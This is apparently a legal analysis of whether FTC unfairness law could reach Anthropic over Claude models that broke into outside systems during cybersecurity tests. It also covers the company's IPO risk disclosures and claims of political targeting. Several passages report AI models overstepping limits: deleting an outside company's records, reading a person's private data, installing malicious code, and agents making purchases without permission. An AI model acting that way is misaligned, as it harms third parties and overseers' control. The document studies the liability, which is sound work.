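Substantial injury usually means lost money, although an unwarranted risk to health or safety can also qualify. Trivial or speculative harm does not qualify, and emotional distress ordinarily doesn't either. But a small harm to many people can be substantial, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm. The FTC generally relies on consumers to avoid harm by choosing among products, but it does not expect them to hire experts to test everything they buy. When it weighs a practice's harm against its benefits, it also counts the burdens a remedy would place on society, including weaker incentives to innovate.

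In an early case, International Harvester made tractors that could spray hot gasoline when the driver loosened the fuel cap. The FTC (1984) decided that the company's failure to warn farmers was unfair but not deceptive.

### Wyndham and weak security

The FTC began suing companies over poor data security in 2005, and most of them settled. The hotel company Wyndham fought its suit, which led to *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), a decision of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia.

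Hackers broke into Wyndham's network three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that the hackers took payment card details from more than 619,000 consumers and ran up at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. It blamed Wyndham for having no firewalls at critical points, storing card details in readable text and allowing easily guessed passwords. One hotel's system, made by Micros, had "micros" as both the username and the password.

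Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimize the business itself. The Third Circuit disagreed, because a company can be liable for harm it should have foreseen even if someone else caused the harm more directly. The court also said the FTC can act on likely injury. When Wyndham complained that nobody had told it which security measures the law required, the court answered that the test is a cost-benefit analysis, which compares the probability and size of the harm with what stronger security would cost consumers.

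On this reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse poor controls by saying that a model, not an employee, took the harmful step. The FTC would still have to show that the developer had neglected precautions that were worth their cost, because it could not require that a model never cause harm.

*Wyndham*, however, also involved an alleged false claim. Wyndham's privacy policy had allegedly overstated its security, so customers had no reason to book elsewhere, which was part of why they could not avoid the injury. The court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, and it took the FTC's allegations as true.

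### LabMD and the order that was too vague

Three years later, the FTC lost *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) in the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta. LabMD was a medical laboratory that tested for cancer. A file-sharing program, installed on its billing manager's computer against company policy, exposed a file containing personal information about 9,300 people. A security firm downloaded the file, tried to sell LabMD its services and later arranged for the FTC to receive a copy.

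An administrative judge at the FTC dismissed the case against LabMD because the agency had not proved that substantial injury had occurred or was likely. The commissioners reversed that decision, finding that the disclosure itself had harmed people's privacy. *11th Circuit to FTC*, an account of the case by the law firm Paul Hastings, says they also held that a practice may be unfair if the possible injury is large, even if it is unlikely. The commissioners ordered LabMD to maintain a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

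The appeals court assumed, for the sake of argument, that LabMD's carelessness was unfair, but struck down the order because it did not require LabMD to stop doing anything in particular. The judges imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD had left out some security measure, "x." One expert would testify that a reasonable program needs x, an equally qualified expert would disagree, and the judge could not use the order to decide who was right. If the judge ordered x and it failed, the FTC could come back for y and then z, until the court was in effect managing the company. The Washington Legal Foundation (2018), which had supported Wyndham in the earlier case, noted that the FTC could never prove a violation of such an order by clear and convincing evidence.

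An order to make Claude "safe," or to run a "reasonable" AI safety program, would have the same weakness. It might be even harder to enforce, because people disagree about how to test a model's safety. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) concluded that the decision limits the FTC's power to impose a broad security program without specific measures.

A narrower order would have a better chance in court. The Eleventh Circuit suggested that the FTC could have ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs. An AI equivalent might require a developer to have staff confirm that the test machine cannot reach the internet before testing a model's hacking skills with its safeguards off.

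The court also said that, to be unfair, a practice must both cause substantial injury and violate a well-established legal policy found in a statute, court decisions or the Constitution. The FTC had written in 1980 that consumer injury could be enough by itself. This disagreement might not matter much for the Claude intrusions, because negligence law could supply the policy, as the court assumed it did for LabMD.

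*LabMD* is binding only in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. But a company can appeal an FTC administrative order in any circuit where it does business, so Anthropic could probably choose the Eleventh. It would not have that choice if the FTC sued in a federal court in California.

### Whether third parties count as consumers

Section 45(n) requires injury to "consumers" but does not define the word. Businesses count as consumers when they buy something. The companies whose systems Claude entered were not acting as Anthropic's customers, so Anthropic could argue that the test does not protect them.

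The best precedent against that argument is the Ninth Circuit's *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.* (2010), which is binding in California. Neovi ran Qchex, a website where users could create and send checks without properly proving that the bank account was theirs. Over six years, Qchex froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud, and the holders of those accounts had created checks worth over $402 million. Many of the victims were people and organizations whose bank accounts the fraudsters had used, not Qchex's own users. They included Goldman Sachs, the University of Chicago and the FTC itself.

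The court upheld the FTC's case without asking whether the victims had ever done business with Qchex. It also held that the FTC did not have to prove deceit or actual knowledge of the harm, as long as the injury was a predictable consequence of the company's actions. Similarly, the laboratory in *LabMD* provided its diagnoses to physicians, but the FTC and the court called the people in the exposed file consumers.

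Neither court directly decided whether a business that isn't a customer can be a consumer. In *Neovi*, the FTC would probably have won on the individual victims alone, even if Goldman Sachs wasn't a consumer. The victims were also using an ordinary consumer service, a bank account, while a company that a model attacks during a research test may have no connection to a consumer transaction. Individuals who aren't a developer's customers therefore very likely count as consumers. Businesses might too, but a case with only corporate victims would be risky for the FTC.

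### An outside company

An outside company's injury could include repairs, lost data and staff time. Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records during its intrusion, which is a more concrete harm than looking at them. The FTC would need to show that the victims' losses were more than trivial, but nobody appears to have published a dollar figure for them.

Even a company that improves its own security cannot opt out of a test it doesn't know about. The companies that installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious code are a weaker example because, by Anthropic's account, they were screening new packages for malware.

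The FTC would also have to show that the harm was predictable. Anthropic could say that it believed the test machines were offline and that an outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises. Irregular's involvement would not necessarily protect Anthropic, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Neovi* that a company is still responsible for its own part in a harm when others contributed to it. The mistaken belief is a better defense, at least for the intrusions before 23 July, when Anthropic started checking its records. A similar intrusion now would be much harder to call unforeseeable, as the judges in *Wyndham* said of the second and third hacks in that case.

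### A person whose data a model viewed

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read personal information about at least one individual. That person easily counts as a consumer under *LabMD* and could not have prevented the intrusion.

The FTC would have difficulty showing a substantial injury. There is no public evidence that anyone misused the information or that it spread further. The FTC could repeat its position that unauthorized disclosure is itself a harm, but the appeals court in *LabMD* only assumed this was correct. That case also involved the records of 9,300 people, while this one involves one person's record. The FTC would have a stronger argument if a model had copied a large set of medical or financial records to a place where criminals could find them, because the risk of concrete harm would be significant even before anyone lost money.

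### A paying user whose agent acted without permission

An unfairness case would be easiest to bring if an agent spent a customer's money without permission, for example by buying a plane ticket when asked only to compare flights. The customer is plainly a consumer, and unwanted spending is an ordinary kind of injury. None of the Claude incidents that Anthropic has disclosed was of this kind.

A short Ninth Circuit (2010) ruling on InterBill is a close precedent. InterBill processed debits from people's bank accounts that they had not authorized, and it either knew this or consciously avoided knowing. The court upheld a finding of unfairness and an order for $1,779,700 in restitution. A developer would be in a similar position if it ignored thousands of complaints about unwanted purchases, but not if its agent malfunctioned once.

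The developer's best defense would be that the customer could have avoided the loss. The FTC would have a weak case if the product clearly offered to ask before each purchase and the customer turned that setting off, but a much stronger one if the setting was hard to find or the agent ignored it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) similarly argues that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm when platforms covertly block their agents.

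Harm can still count even if victims later get a refund. In *Neovi*, Qchex argued that fraud victims could get their money back from their banks, but the judges accepted that this took time, trouble and money, and that victims could not use the missing funds in the meantime.

### Weighing the harm in numbers

A hypothetical example shows how the last part of the test might work. A company sells an agent to a million users. In a typical year, the agent makes unwanted purchases that cost 100,000 of them $20 each. The company could prevent this by making the agent ask before it buys anything, which would take about 50 cents' worth of each user's time a year.

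The same company tests its models on machines not fully cut off from the internet. About once in 50 years, a model gets out and does $2 million of damage to one outside business. Proper checks would delay new products and raise prices slightly, which would cost consumers a total of $100,000 a year.

| | Agent buys without asking | Test machines can reach the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 100,000 users | One outside business |
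| Loss per victim | $20 | $2 million |
| Total loss when it happens | $2 million | $2 million |
| Frequency | Every year | Once in 50 years |
| Average loss per year | $2 million | $40,000 |
| Cost to consumers of preventing it, per year | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Does the loss outweigh the benefit of doing nothing? | Yes | No |

The total loss is the same in both cases, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether it is spread over many people or falls on a single business. The results differ because the purchases happen every year and the intrusion almost never does. A rare event can still fail the test if it does enough damage. If the intrusion did $20 million of damage, the average loss would be $400,000 a year, four times the cost of preventing it.

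Anthropic would have trouble arguing that such intrusions are as rare as in this example, because four happened within about seven months. The open connection was a mistake, so any benefit from it would also be hard to identify. A developer that deliberately gave a model internet access to make a test more realistic could at least claim that the public gained from better testing.

The result also depends on which benefits count. In its 2014 case against Apple over purchases children made in apps without their parents' consent, the FTC's majority counted only the benefits of the billing practice it was challenging, not the value of Apple's products as a whole. Under that approach, the company in the example could not use the agent's general usefulness to justify the missing confirmation step, even if its users valued the agent at a total of $50 million a year, far more than they lose to unwanted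 purchases.

### The argument that unfairness fits AI safety

Deception law does little for someone who never saw a developer's claims. If a model enters a database during a test, the database's owner cannot protect themselves by comparing developers, reading a warning or canceling a subscription. Only the developer and its partners can prevent the harm. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that work on making models behave well has mostly concerned the relationship between the provider and the user, leaving out third parties.

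*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) argues that the FTC could step in when a company sells AI that doesn't work and the failures cause consumers substantial harm. This argument applies better to a faulty agent than to an unreleased model, which nobody has bought.

In *Unfairness, Reconstructed*, the legal scholar Luke Herrine offers a broader theory. He writes that for four decades officials of both parties thought consumer protection was meant to help people make informed choices, and that regulators had more recently begun to look beyond that goal. The older view does little for bystanders, because they make no choice that better information could improve. They have a much stronger case if the law also protects people from harmful business conduct in general.

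### The argument that it stretches consumer law too far

In *FTC Busts Check-Issuing Website for Unfair Practices* (2010), the law professor Eric Goldman accepted that Qchex had to be stopped but was troubled by the court's reasoning. He called unfairness "unbelievably subjective and malleable." He also objected that the court seemed to blame Qchex because the fraud could not have happened without it, which is also true of fraud on PayPal and many other online services. The same reasoning could make an AI developer responsible for almost anything its model did, although the requirement that the harm be predictable limits this.

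The FTC has overreached with its unfairness authority before. In 1978 it tried to ban all advertising aimed at children, partly because it considered such advertising immoral. Congress responded by refusing to fund the agency, which shut down for several days, as the Eleventh Circuit recounted in *LabMD*. J. Howard Beales, a later head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, described the agency's approach in the 1970s as a misuse of its power. But he also thought the agency had overcorrected in the 1990s by almost never using its unfairness authority.

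Ferguson made a newer version of this argument in his Rytr dissent. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the unfairness charge was that Rytr's service could generate many reviews without regard for accuracy. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* quotes Ferguson's warning that banning a tool because someone might use it for fraud "threatens to turn honest innovators into lawbreakers." The FTC adopted his reasoning when it set the Rytr order aside.

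That reasoning would help Anthropic less with the 2026 intrusions, which caused actual harm and involved no misuse by users. Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when cybersecurity tests they set up result in hacks.

Critics could still object that the tests protect the public by revealing what a model can do. A developer that feared an unfairness charge might run fewer tests or search less thoroughly for incidents afterwards, and the FTC would have to count that as a drawback of a remedy. An outside business can also sue for its own losses, perhaps for negligence. FTC enforcement is easier to justify when an agent costs many customers $20 each, because hardly any of them would sue.

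## What Anthropic had to tell investors

While the FTC was gathering evidence about Anthropic, the company was preparing its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. In the United States, a company planning an IPO must file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. The main part is the prospectus, which covers the company's business, finances and risk factors (what could make the shares lose value). SEC staff comment on the statement, the company amends it, and the sale can go ahead once the SEC declares it effective. The SEC does not vouch for what the company says, and Anthropic had to state on the cover of its S-1 that no regulator had ruled on the prospectus's accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

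### From the confidential draft to the first trades

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The public version followed on 26 October. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the SEC's filing system accepted the document at 9:00 a.m. Eastern time, with the price range and number of shares left blank.

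Both were still blank in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of 2 November, which mainly added third-quarter results. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) puts revenue at almost $17.0 billion. Anthropic set the terms in a second amendment on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) puts the offering at 825 million shares, and Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO* puts the planned proceeds at around $61 billion.

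The final price, set on 18 November, was $83 a share, above the range. The sale raised $81.3 billion. At that price, 825 million shares would have raised only about $68.5 billion, which suggests the offering grew to about 980 million shares.

| Date (2026) | Share sale | FTC investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic announces its confidential draft | |
| 30 September | | FTC spokesperson confirms the investigation |
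| 14 October | | FTC demands documents |
| 26 October | Anthropic files the S-1 publicly | FTC demands testimony |
| 2 November | Anthropic files its first amendment | |
| 10 November | Anthropic sets a range of $70 to $78 | |
| 18 November | Anthropic prices the shares at $83 | |
| 19 November | Trading begins on Nasdaq | |

Axios's summary of Curi's story said the testimony demand came on Anthropic's "IPO pitch day," which is only loosely true, in that a published prospectus is itself a pitch to investors. SEC staff let companies keep a draft confidential on condition that they publish the registration statement at least 15 days before the roadshow, the formal presentations to investors. Counting from 26 October, the roadshow could start no earlier than 10 November, the day Anthropic announced its price range. SEC rules allow private talks with large investors before then, so Anthropic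 may have been pitching to some of them for weeks.

### What the S-1 says about the FTC

In its S-1, Anthropic disclosed that the FTC had demanded documents on subjects ranging from privacy to product safety. The company warned of significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

None of the press accounts gives a dollar estimate from the filing, and companies rarely have one at this stage. Under US accounting rules, a company records a loss from a legal dispute only when the loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. Facebook did this in April 2019, when it set aside $3 billion for an FTC case it settled three months later. If Anthropic does the same, its quarterly accounts could show how serious the case has become before the FTC announces anything.

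The warning about the FTC is one of several about liability. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors that people might sue it for negligence, defective products or failing to warn them about what its models or agents could do. Anthropic said that courts had not settled whether an AI system is a product or a service, and that the answer could affect how much the company has to pay.

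Anthropic was worried about government action before the FTC sent any demand. On 2 October, more than three weeks before the public could read the prospectus, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) described warnings in it about such action. The public version also includes a warning about "disproportionate regulatory action," Stanciuc reported.

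### Whether Anthropic disclosed the testimony demands

The S-1 of 26 October probably does not mention the demands for testimony. The SEC's system had accepted the filing by 9:00 a.m., and Axios published the news five hours later. The FTC may have sent the demands before 9:00, but Anthropic would have had almost no time to disclose them.

It is less clear whether Anthropic added them afterwards. No news outlet appears to have reported that either amendment or the final prospectus mentions them. This is only weak evidence that they were left out, because coverage of the amendments focused on the price and the third-quarter results. Anthropic did update some of its risk factors in the first amendment. Rijo found a new statement that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up AI progress, which is one of the conditions in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

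Anthropic may not have had to tell investors about the demand for testimony. SEC rules require a company to describe important legal proceedings, including any that it knows a government agency is contemplating, but an investigation does not automatically count as one. In *Richman v. Goldman Sachs* (2012), a federal judge in New York held that the bank did not have to reveal that SEC staff were planning to recommend charges against it. A demand for testimony usually comes well before that point.

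A company that chooses to discuss an investigation must still not mislead investors by omission. If the final prospectus mentioned only a demand for documents, an investor could argue that Anthropic had made the inquiry look less advanced than it was. Anthropic could answer that the testimony demands had been in the news since 26 October and that the filing already disclosed the main risk, an FTC case about its products. That would probably be enough. Anthropic would find it harder to defend a statement that the FTC "may" seek testimony in the future, because the FTC had already demanded it.

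### What makes a fact material to an investor

Securities law, like Section 5, covers a false statement or omission only if it is material, but materiality depends on its importance to investors rather than consumers. The Supreme Court defined the term in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what shareholders were told before they voted on a merger. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a lower standard, that an investor *might* consider the fact important, because it feared that companies would protect themselves by burying shareholders in trivial information.

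Investigations are harder to judge because nobody knows how they will end. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had publicly denied merger talks that were under way. The Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its magnitude. An unlikely event can therefore be material if it would transform the company.

The *Basic* test helps explain why the S-1 warns of catastrophe. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how Anthropic's lawyers would handle such a strange risk factor. Under that test, the lawyers did not need to think a disaster was likely to consider it material. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so the losses could exceed the value of the company.

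A fact can be material under one law and not the other. In the hypothetical example, an agent's unwanted purchases cost its users $2 million a year. A promise that the agent always asks before buying would be material to those users, but the sum would hardly matter to investors in a company worth more than $1 trillion, unless it pointed to a wider problem. The FTC's demand for testimony is closer to the reverse, because an investor might well care that executives must answer questions under oath, while someone choosing a chatbot probably would not.

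An investor who sues must also prove that the information was important in context, and cannot rely on the presumptions of materiality that help the FTC.

### Liability for a misleading prospectus

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue over a false or misleading registration statement without showing that the company meant to mislead them. Directors, underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) and the executives who signed the statement can also be liable, but they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully. The chief executive has to sign, so Dario Amodei could be sued personally.

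Courts judge the registration statement as it stood when it became effective, normally on or just before the day of pricing. Anthropic therefore had to keep its description of the investigation accurate until about 18 November.

Under Section 11, an investor can recover at most the offering price minus what the shares were worth at the time of the suit, or minus the price at which the investor sold them. Someone who paid $83 for a share now worth $90 has no damages, even if the prospectus was misleading. If the shares fall to $60, that investor can claim at most $23 a share, and less if Anthropic proves that part of the fall had another cause.

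A second rule, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, covers false statements made at any time in connection with trading in the shares, including statements outside the prospectus. But an investor who sues under it must prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

These rules give companies a reason to warn too much. Congress gave companies some protection for forecasts that come with meaningful cautions, but not in IPOs. Courts apply a similar principle of their own, so specific warnings are still useful in an IPO. The risk factors section of Anthropic's S-1 runs to about 94 pages, and Almazora, citing Reuters, notes that the section was shorter in an earlier confidential version.

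### Risks that have already happened

A warning can be misleading if it describes something that has already happened as a possibility. An investor who reads that hackers "could" steal a company's data will probably assume that the company knows of no such theft.

An FTC investigation can also lead to a case over what a company told its investors, as happened to Facebook. Facebook had told investors that someone might misuse its users' data, when it already knew that a developer had passed data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In July 2019, the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had misled users about privacy. On the same day, Facebook agreed to pay the SEC another $100 million over its statements to investors.

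The Ninth Circuit has applied the principle in two well-known cases. In 2021 it let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had discovered a flaw exposing users' private data and then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2023 it allowed a similar suit against Facebook over Cambridge Analytica. The Supreme Court agreed to review the Facebook ruling but dismissed the case without deciding it. The Sixth Circuit was less strict in a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, reasoning that investors read risk factors as warnings about the future, not as reports on the present.

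Anthropic's lawyers seem to have written the S-1 with the stricter rule in mind. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's statement that the company's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented." Anthropic is disclosing that this has already happened, as well as warning that it could happen again. It likewise states as fact that it has received the FTC's demand and that the intrusions during cybersecurity tests took place.

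Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by more than a month. According to Almazora, the company wanted to strengthen its protection against theft first, and warned that similar pauses could delay revenue and help competitors.

Other passages are more open to challenge. Anthropic warns that AI systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention." An investor could object that Claude had already broken into outside systems without anyone telling it to attack real companies. Anthropic would reply that four intrusions are not harm "at scale" and that it describes them elsewhere in the same document. Courts read a prospectus as a whole, so that reply would probably succeed. The accuracy of the new sentence about AI progress depends more on timing. If Anthropic had already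 met its own definition when the registration statement became effective, "may imminently meet" would have been inaccurate.

### A fine compared with a change to the product

Facebook paid the FTC a $5 billion fine in 2019. Before Anthropic set its price range, press reports that Rijo collected suggested the company might be worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At $1.5 trillion, a fine that size would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's value.

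That valuation may be too high. The second amendment gave no valuation, but Bot Mutiny calculated one from the amendment's share counts. Anthropic would have about 13.1 billion shares after the offering, or 15.9 billion including employees' stock options and similar awards. At $83 a share, it would be worth about $1.09 trillion or $1.32 trillion. The fine would then be between 0.4% and 0.5% of its value, which does not change the conclusion.

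A fine of that size would still be about five times Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit of $974 million, and the company made an operating loss in the third quarter. But Anthropic could pay it from its cash on hand, which Mowshowitz puts at $131 billion.

An FTC order to change Claude could cost much more than the fine, because it could reduce revenue every year. Suppose the order made Anthropic add so many confirmation steps to its agents that the company permanently lost 1% of its revenue, or about $680 million a year at the third quarter's rate. If the company's value also fell by 1%, shareholders would lose $15 billion of the assumed $1.5 trillion, three times the fine.

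Under *Basic*, an investor would also consider how likely each outcome is. The chances in this table are invented.

| | Fine | Forced product change |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if it happens | $5 billion | $60 billion (4% of $1.5 trillion) |
| Chance | 20% | 5% |
| Average expected loss | $1 billion | $3 billion |

In this calculation, the change to the product is a quarter as likely as the fine but three times as important to an investor, which is a reason to take the warning about model design more seriously than the one about costs. The result could easily be different, since an order that only required better record-keeping might cost Anthropic almost nothing. Courts don't use a fixed percentage to decide what is material. SEC staff have warned companies against treating everything below 5% as immaterial, partly because a small sum can reveal a problem in an important part of the business.

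### Assuring customers while warning investors

Anthropic tells customers that safety is a reason to buy Claude and tells investors that its safety measures may fail. The law encourages both statements. Salespeople want to reassure hesitant buyers, and securities lawyers want every serious danger disclosed in writing in case the share price falls.

The two messages are often about different things. Claude can be reliable enough for office work today even if much more capable models would be very dangerous. The messages conflict only when they describe the same product at the same time, as they may with safeguards. In July, Anthropic said that its product safeguards would have blocked the three intrusions it had found. In October, it told investors that its safeguards were incomplete and might not work as intended. Both statements can be true, because the July statement covered only those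 three incidents. A sales page that promised complete protection would be much harder to reconcile with the S-1.

Like Anthropic's other disclosures, the S-1 could help FTC staff show what the company knew. At a hearing, staff might ask an executive when the company learned that people or models had got around its safeguards, and what its sales pages said at the time. Anthropic could fairly point out that risk factors are meant to describe what might go wrong, so a warning that safeguards may fail does not prove that they usually fail.

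Investors could also sue over what Anthropic tells customers. Section 11 covers only the registration statement, but a court can apply Rule 10b-5 to marketing if investors were likely to rely on it. In *Carter-Wallace* (1998), a federal appeals court accepted that drug advertisements in medical journals could mislead investors, because analysts might use the technical details in them to value the company. Now that people can trade Anthropic's shares, the rule might also apply to a product page that makes detailed claims about Claude's test results.

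Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic warned investors too little, and objects that the S-1 mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. In the passage ABC News quotes, Anthropic does use the passive, writing that "concerns have been raised" inside the company and by outsiders, without saying whether its leaders share them. Dario Amodei's own estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity goes well beyond noting that others are concerned.

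Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), a company can be liable if its registration statement gives an opinion it does not hold, or leaves out facts needed to keep an opinion from being misleading. An investor could argue that Anthropic's neutral phrasing hid what its chief executive believes. The argument is weak because Amodei had given his estimate in public, and Nolan repeated it in an article on the day of the filing, so it was already part of the total mix of information available to investors.

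### What the share price can show about the investigation

Investors paid $83 a share, above the original range, even though the FTC's investigation had been public for seven weeks and its demands for testimony for three. Nobody knows what Anthropic could have charged without the investigation. Buyers may have accepted some legal risk because they expected very fast growth.

Anthropic also had no share price on 26 October, since trading began more than three weeks later. Prediction markets offered a rough substitute, and Mowshowitz used them to estimate that Anthropic lost about 4% of its value on news of its third-quarter revenue. They would be little help in isolating the effect of the testimony demands, which became public on the same day as roughly 300 pages of new information about the company.

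Even now, a fine would be hard to detect in Anthropic's share price. If the shares move by 2% on an ordinary day, the company's value changes by $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A $5 billion fine would be hard to distinguish from that movement, even if it came as a complete surprise.

A share price can also rise on bad news if investors expected worse. Facebook's shares rose almost 2% on the day in July 2019 when reporters learned that the FTC had approved the $5 billion settlement. Investors had known for months that a penalty of about that size was coming, and may have been relieved that the terms did not threaten Facebook's business.

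The best test would be to compare how Anthropic's shares and those of similar companies moved over a few hours on a day when the FTC sued Anthropic or closed the investigation, and there was no other major news about the company. A large difference would show how much investors thought the case could cost them, but not whether Anthropic had misled or harmed its customers.

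## Whether Anthropic was singled out

In its S-1, Anthropic warned investors that its views on AI policy could lead to government action that rivals in a similar position might not face. Some of the government's conduct in 2026, especially the Pentagon's, supports that warning. The evidence that the FTC singled Anthropic out is much weaker, mainly because the agency has treated OpenAI nearly the same way.

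### The warning in the S-1

Stanciuc quotes Anthropic's concern that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action." *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the company listed investigations, enforcement, licensing restrictions and visa decisions about its staff. Visa decisions are a practical concern because the government approved H-1B skilled-worker visas for 219 Anthropic employees or recruits between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years.

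Anthropic does not name President Trump or his administration in its IPO filing. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios's view that "the subtext is clear." Anthropic wrote that its positions "have attracted" criticism from influential political figures, so it was describing criticism it had already received as well as a risk. In September, Trump mocked Dario Amodei on social media as a "perfect little angel."

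The positions in question mostly concern regulation. Anthropic has publicly called for AI rules. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) notes that the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but endorsed SB 53, a weaker one that took effect in 2026. Anthropic also told investors that it had supported political groups and expected to continue.

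The warning is poor evidence that anyone targeted Anthropic, because companies selling shares have legal reasons to warn about too many risks rather than too few. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) calls such warnings routine and cites SpaceX, which told investors that worse relations with US agencies could harm its business. But SpaceX described those relations as critical, while Anthropic gets less than 1% of its annual revenue from government contracts. Anthropic was more worried that official hostility would put off commercial customers, and it named its own political views as a possible cause.

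### The argument in three premises

Applied to the FTC, the claim that the government singled Anthropic out for its views depends on three premises:

- The government treated Anthropic differently from comparable companies.
- It did so because of Anthropic's speech.
- The FTC would not have sent its demands otherwise.

Unequal treatment alone would not make the demands unlawful. An agency with limited staff has to choose whom to investigate. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), the Supreme Court let the FTC enforce an order against one company even though its competitors were allegedly doing the same thing.

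Hostility toward Anthropic would not by itself show that the company was singled out either. Suppose FTC staff proposed sending identical demands to Anthropic and OpenAI because of their safety incidents, and an official who disliked Anthropic gladly signed both. The official's motive would be partly political, but Anthropic would have received the demand anyway.

### How the FTC has treated other companies

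Anthropic's best evidence that the FTC treated it unequally is that the agency confirmed sending testimony demands to Anthropic and named no other company. At a minimum, Anthropic received unequal publicity, on the day it introduced itself to investors. But people at other AI companies also received demands, so the FTC may have treated the companies alike except in naming only Anthropic.

OpenAI received a document demand on the same day as Anthropic and, according to Curi, on the same subjects. The investigation also covers other AI companies. Reporters described the FTC's plan to question executives almost four weeks before the S-1 became public, so the testimony demands were probably not a response to the filing.

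The table compares how federal and state authorities have treated the two companies.

| Action | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| FTC study of companion chatbots, September 2025 | Not included | Included |
| Pentagon supply-chain designation, 2026 | Designated | No designation reported |
| Export controls, June 2026 | Applied to its models | None reported |
| Consumer protection suits by Florida, California and eight other states, 2026 | Not a defendant | Defendant |
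| FTC document demand, 14 October 2026 | Received | Received |
| FTC testimony demands, 26 October 2026 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |

OpenAI has had at least as much trouble over consumer protection as Anthropic. Only the Pentagon and the Commerce Department have clearly treated Anthropic worse, and neither enforces Section 5.

The comparison with Google and Meta is more helpful to Anthropic. Both have had similar incidents, yet the FTC has not named either as a recipient of any demand. If incidents alone explained the FTC's choices, one might expect demands to all four companies in October. But the Google and Meta incidents became public after the investigation had begun, and the agency says more demands will follow. OpenAI is also in the same position as Anthropic, so the comparison cannot show that the FTC singled out Anthropic.

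### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon's conduct is better evidence of unequal treatment. In February 2026 Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Nolan recounts that the company had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, treating an American supplier as a danger to national security. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

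Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August, a federal court in California largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it. In September, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation.

The two courts were considering parallel designations under different laws, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The majority on the Washington court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

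The California ruling is the best evidence that part of the government punished Anthropic for its speech. It has limited relevance to the FTC because the case concerned military contracts, not why another agency opened a consumer investigation. The Washington ruling also shows that judges may accept a security reason for acting against Anthropic even when senior officials have been openly hostile to it.

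In this dispute, Anthropic expressed an opinion and also refused contract terms that the Pentagon wanted. The government can argue that it objected to the refusal and would have reacted the same way if Anthropic had never discussed it publicly. As far as anyone has reported, no similar negotiation preceded the FTC's investigation.

### The export controls of June 2026

In June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Such controls can affect domestic business as well as foreign sales. The Weiss Ratings investor newsletter article *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* notes that US rules have long treated disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export.

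Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the controls. It later warned investors in its S-1 that the controls could return, so it seems to have obtained relief by October.

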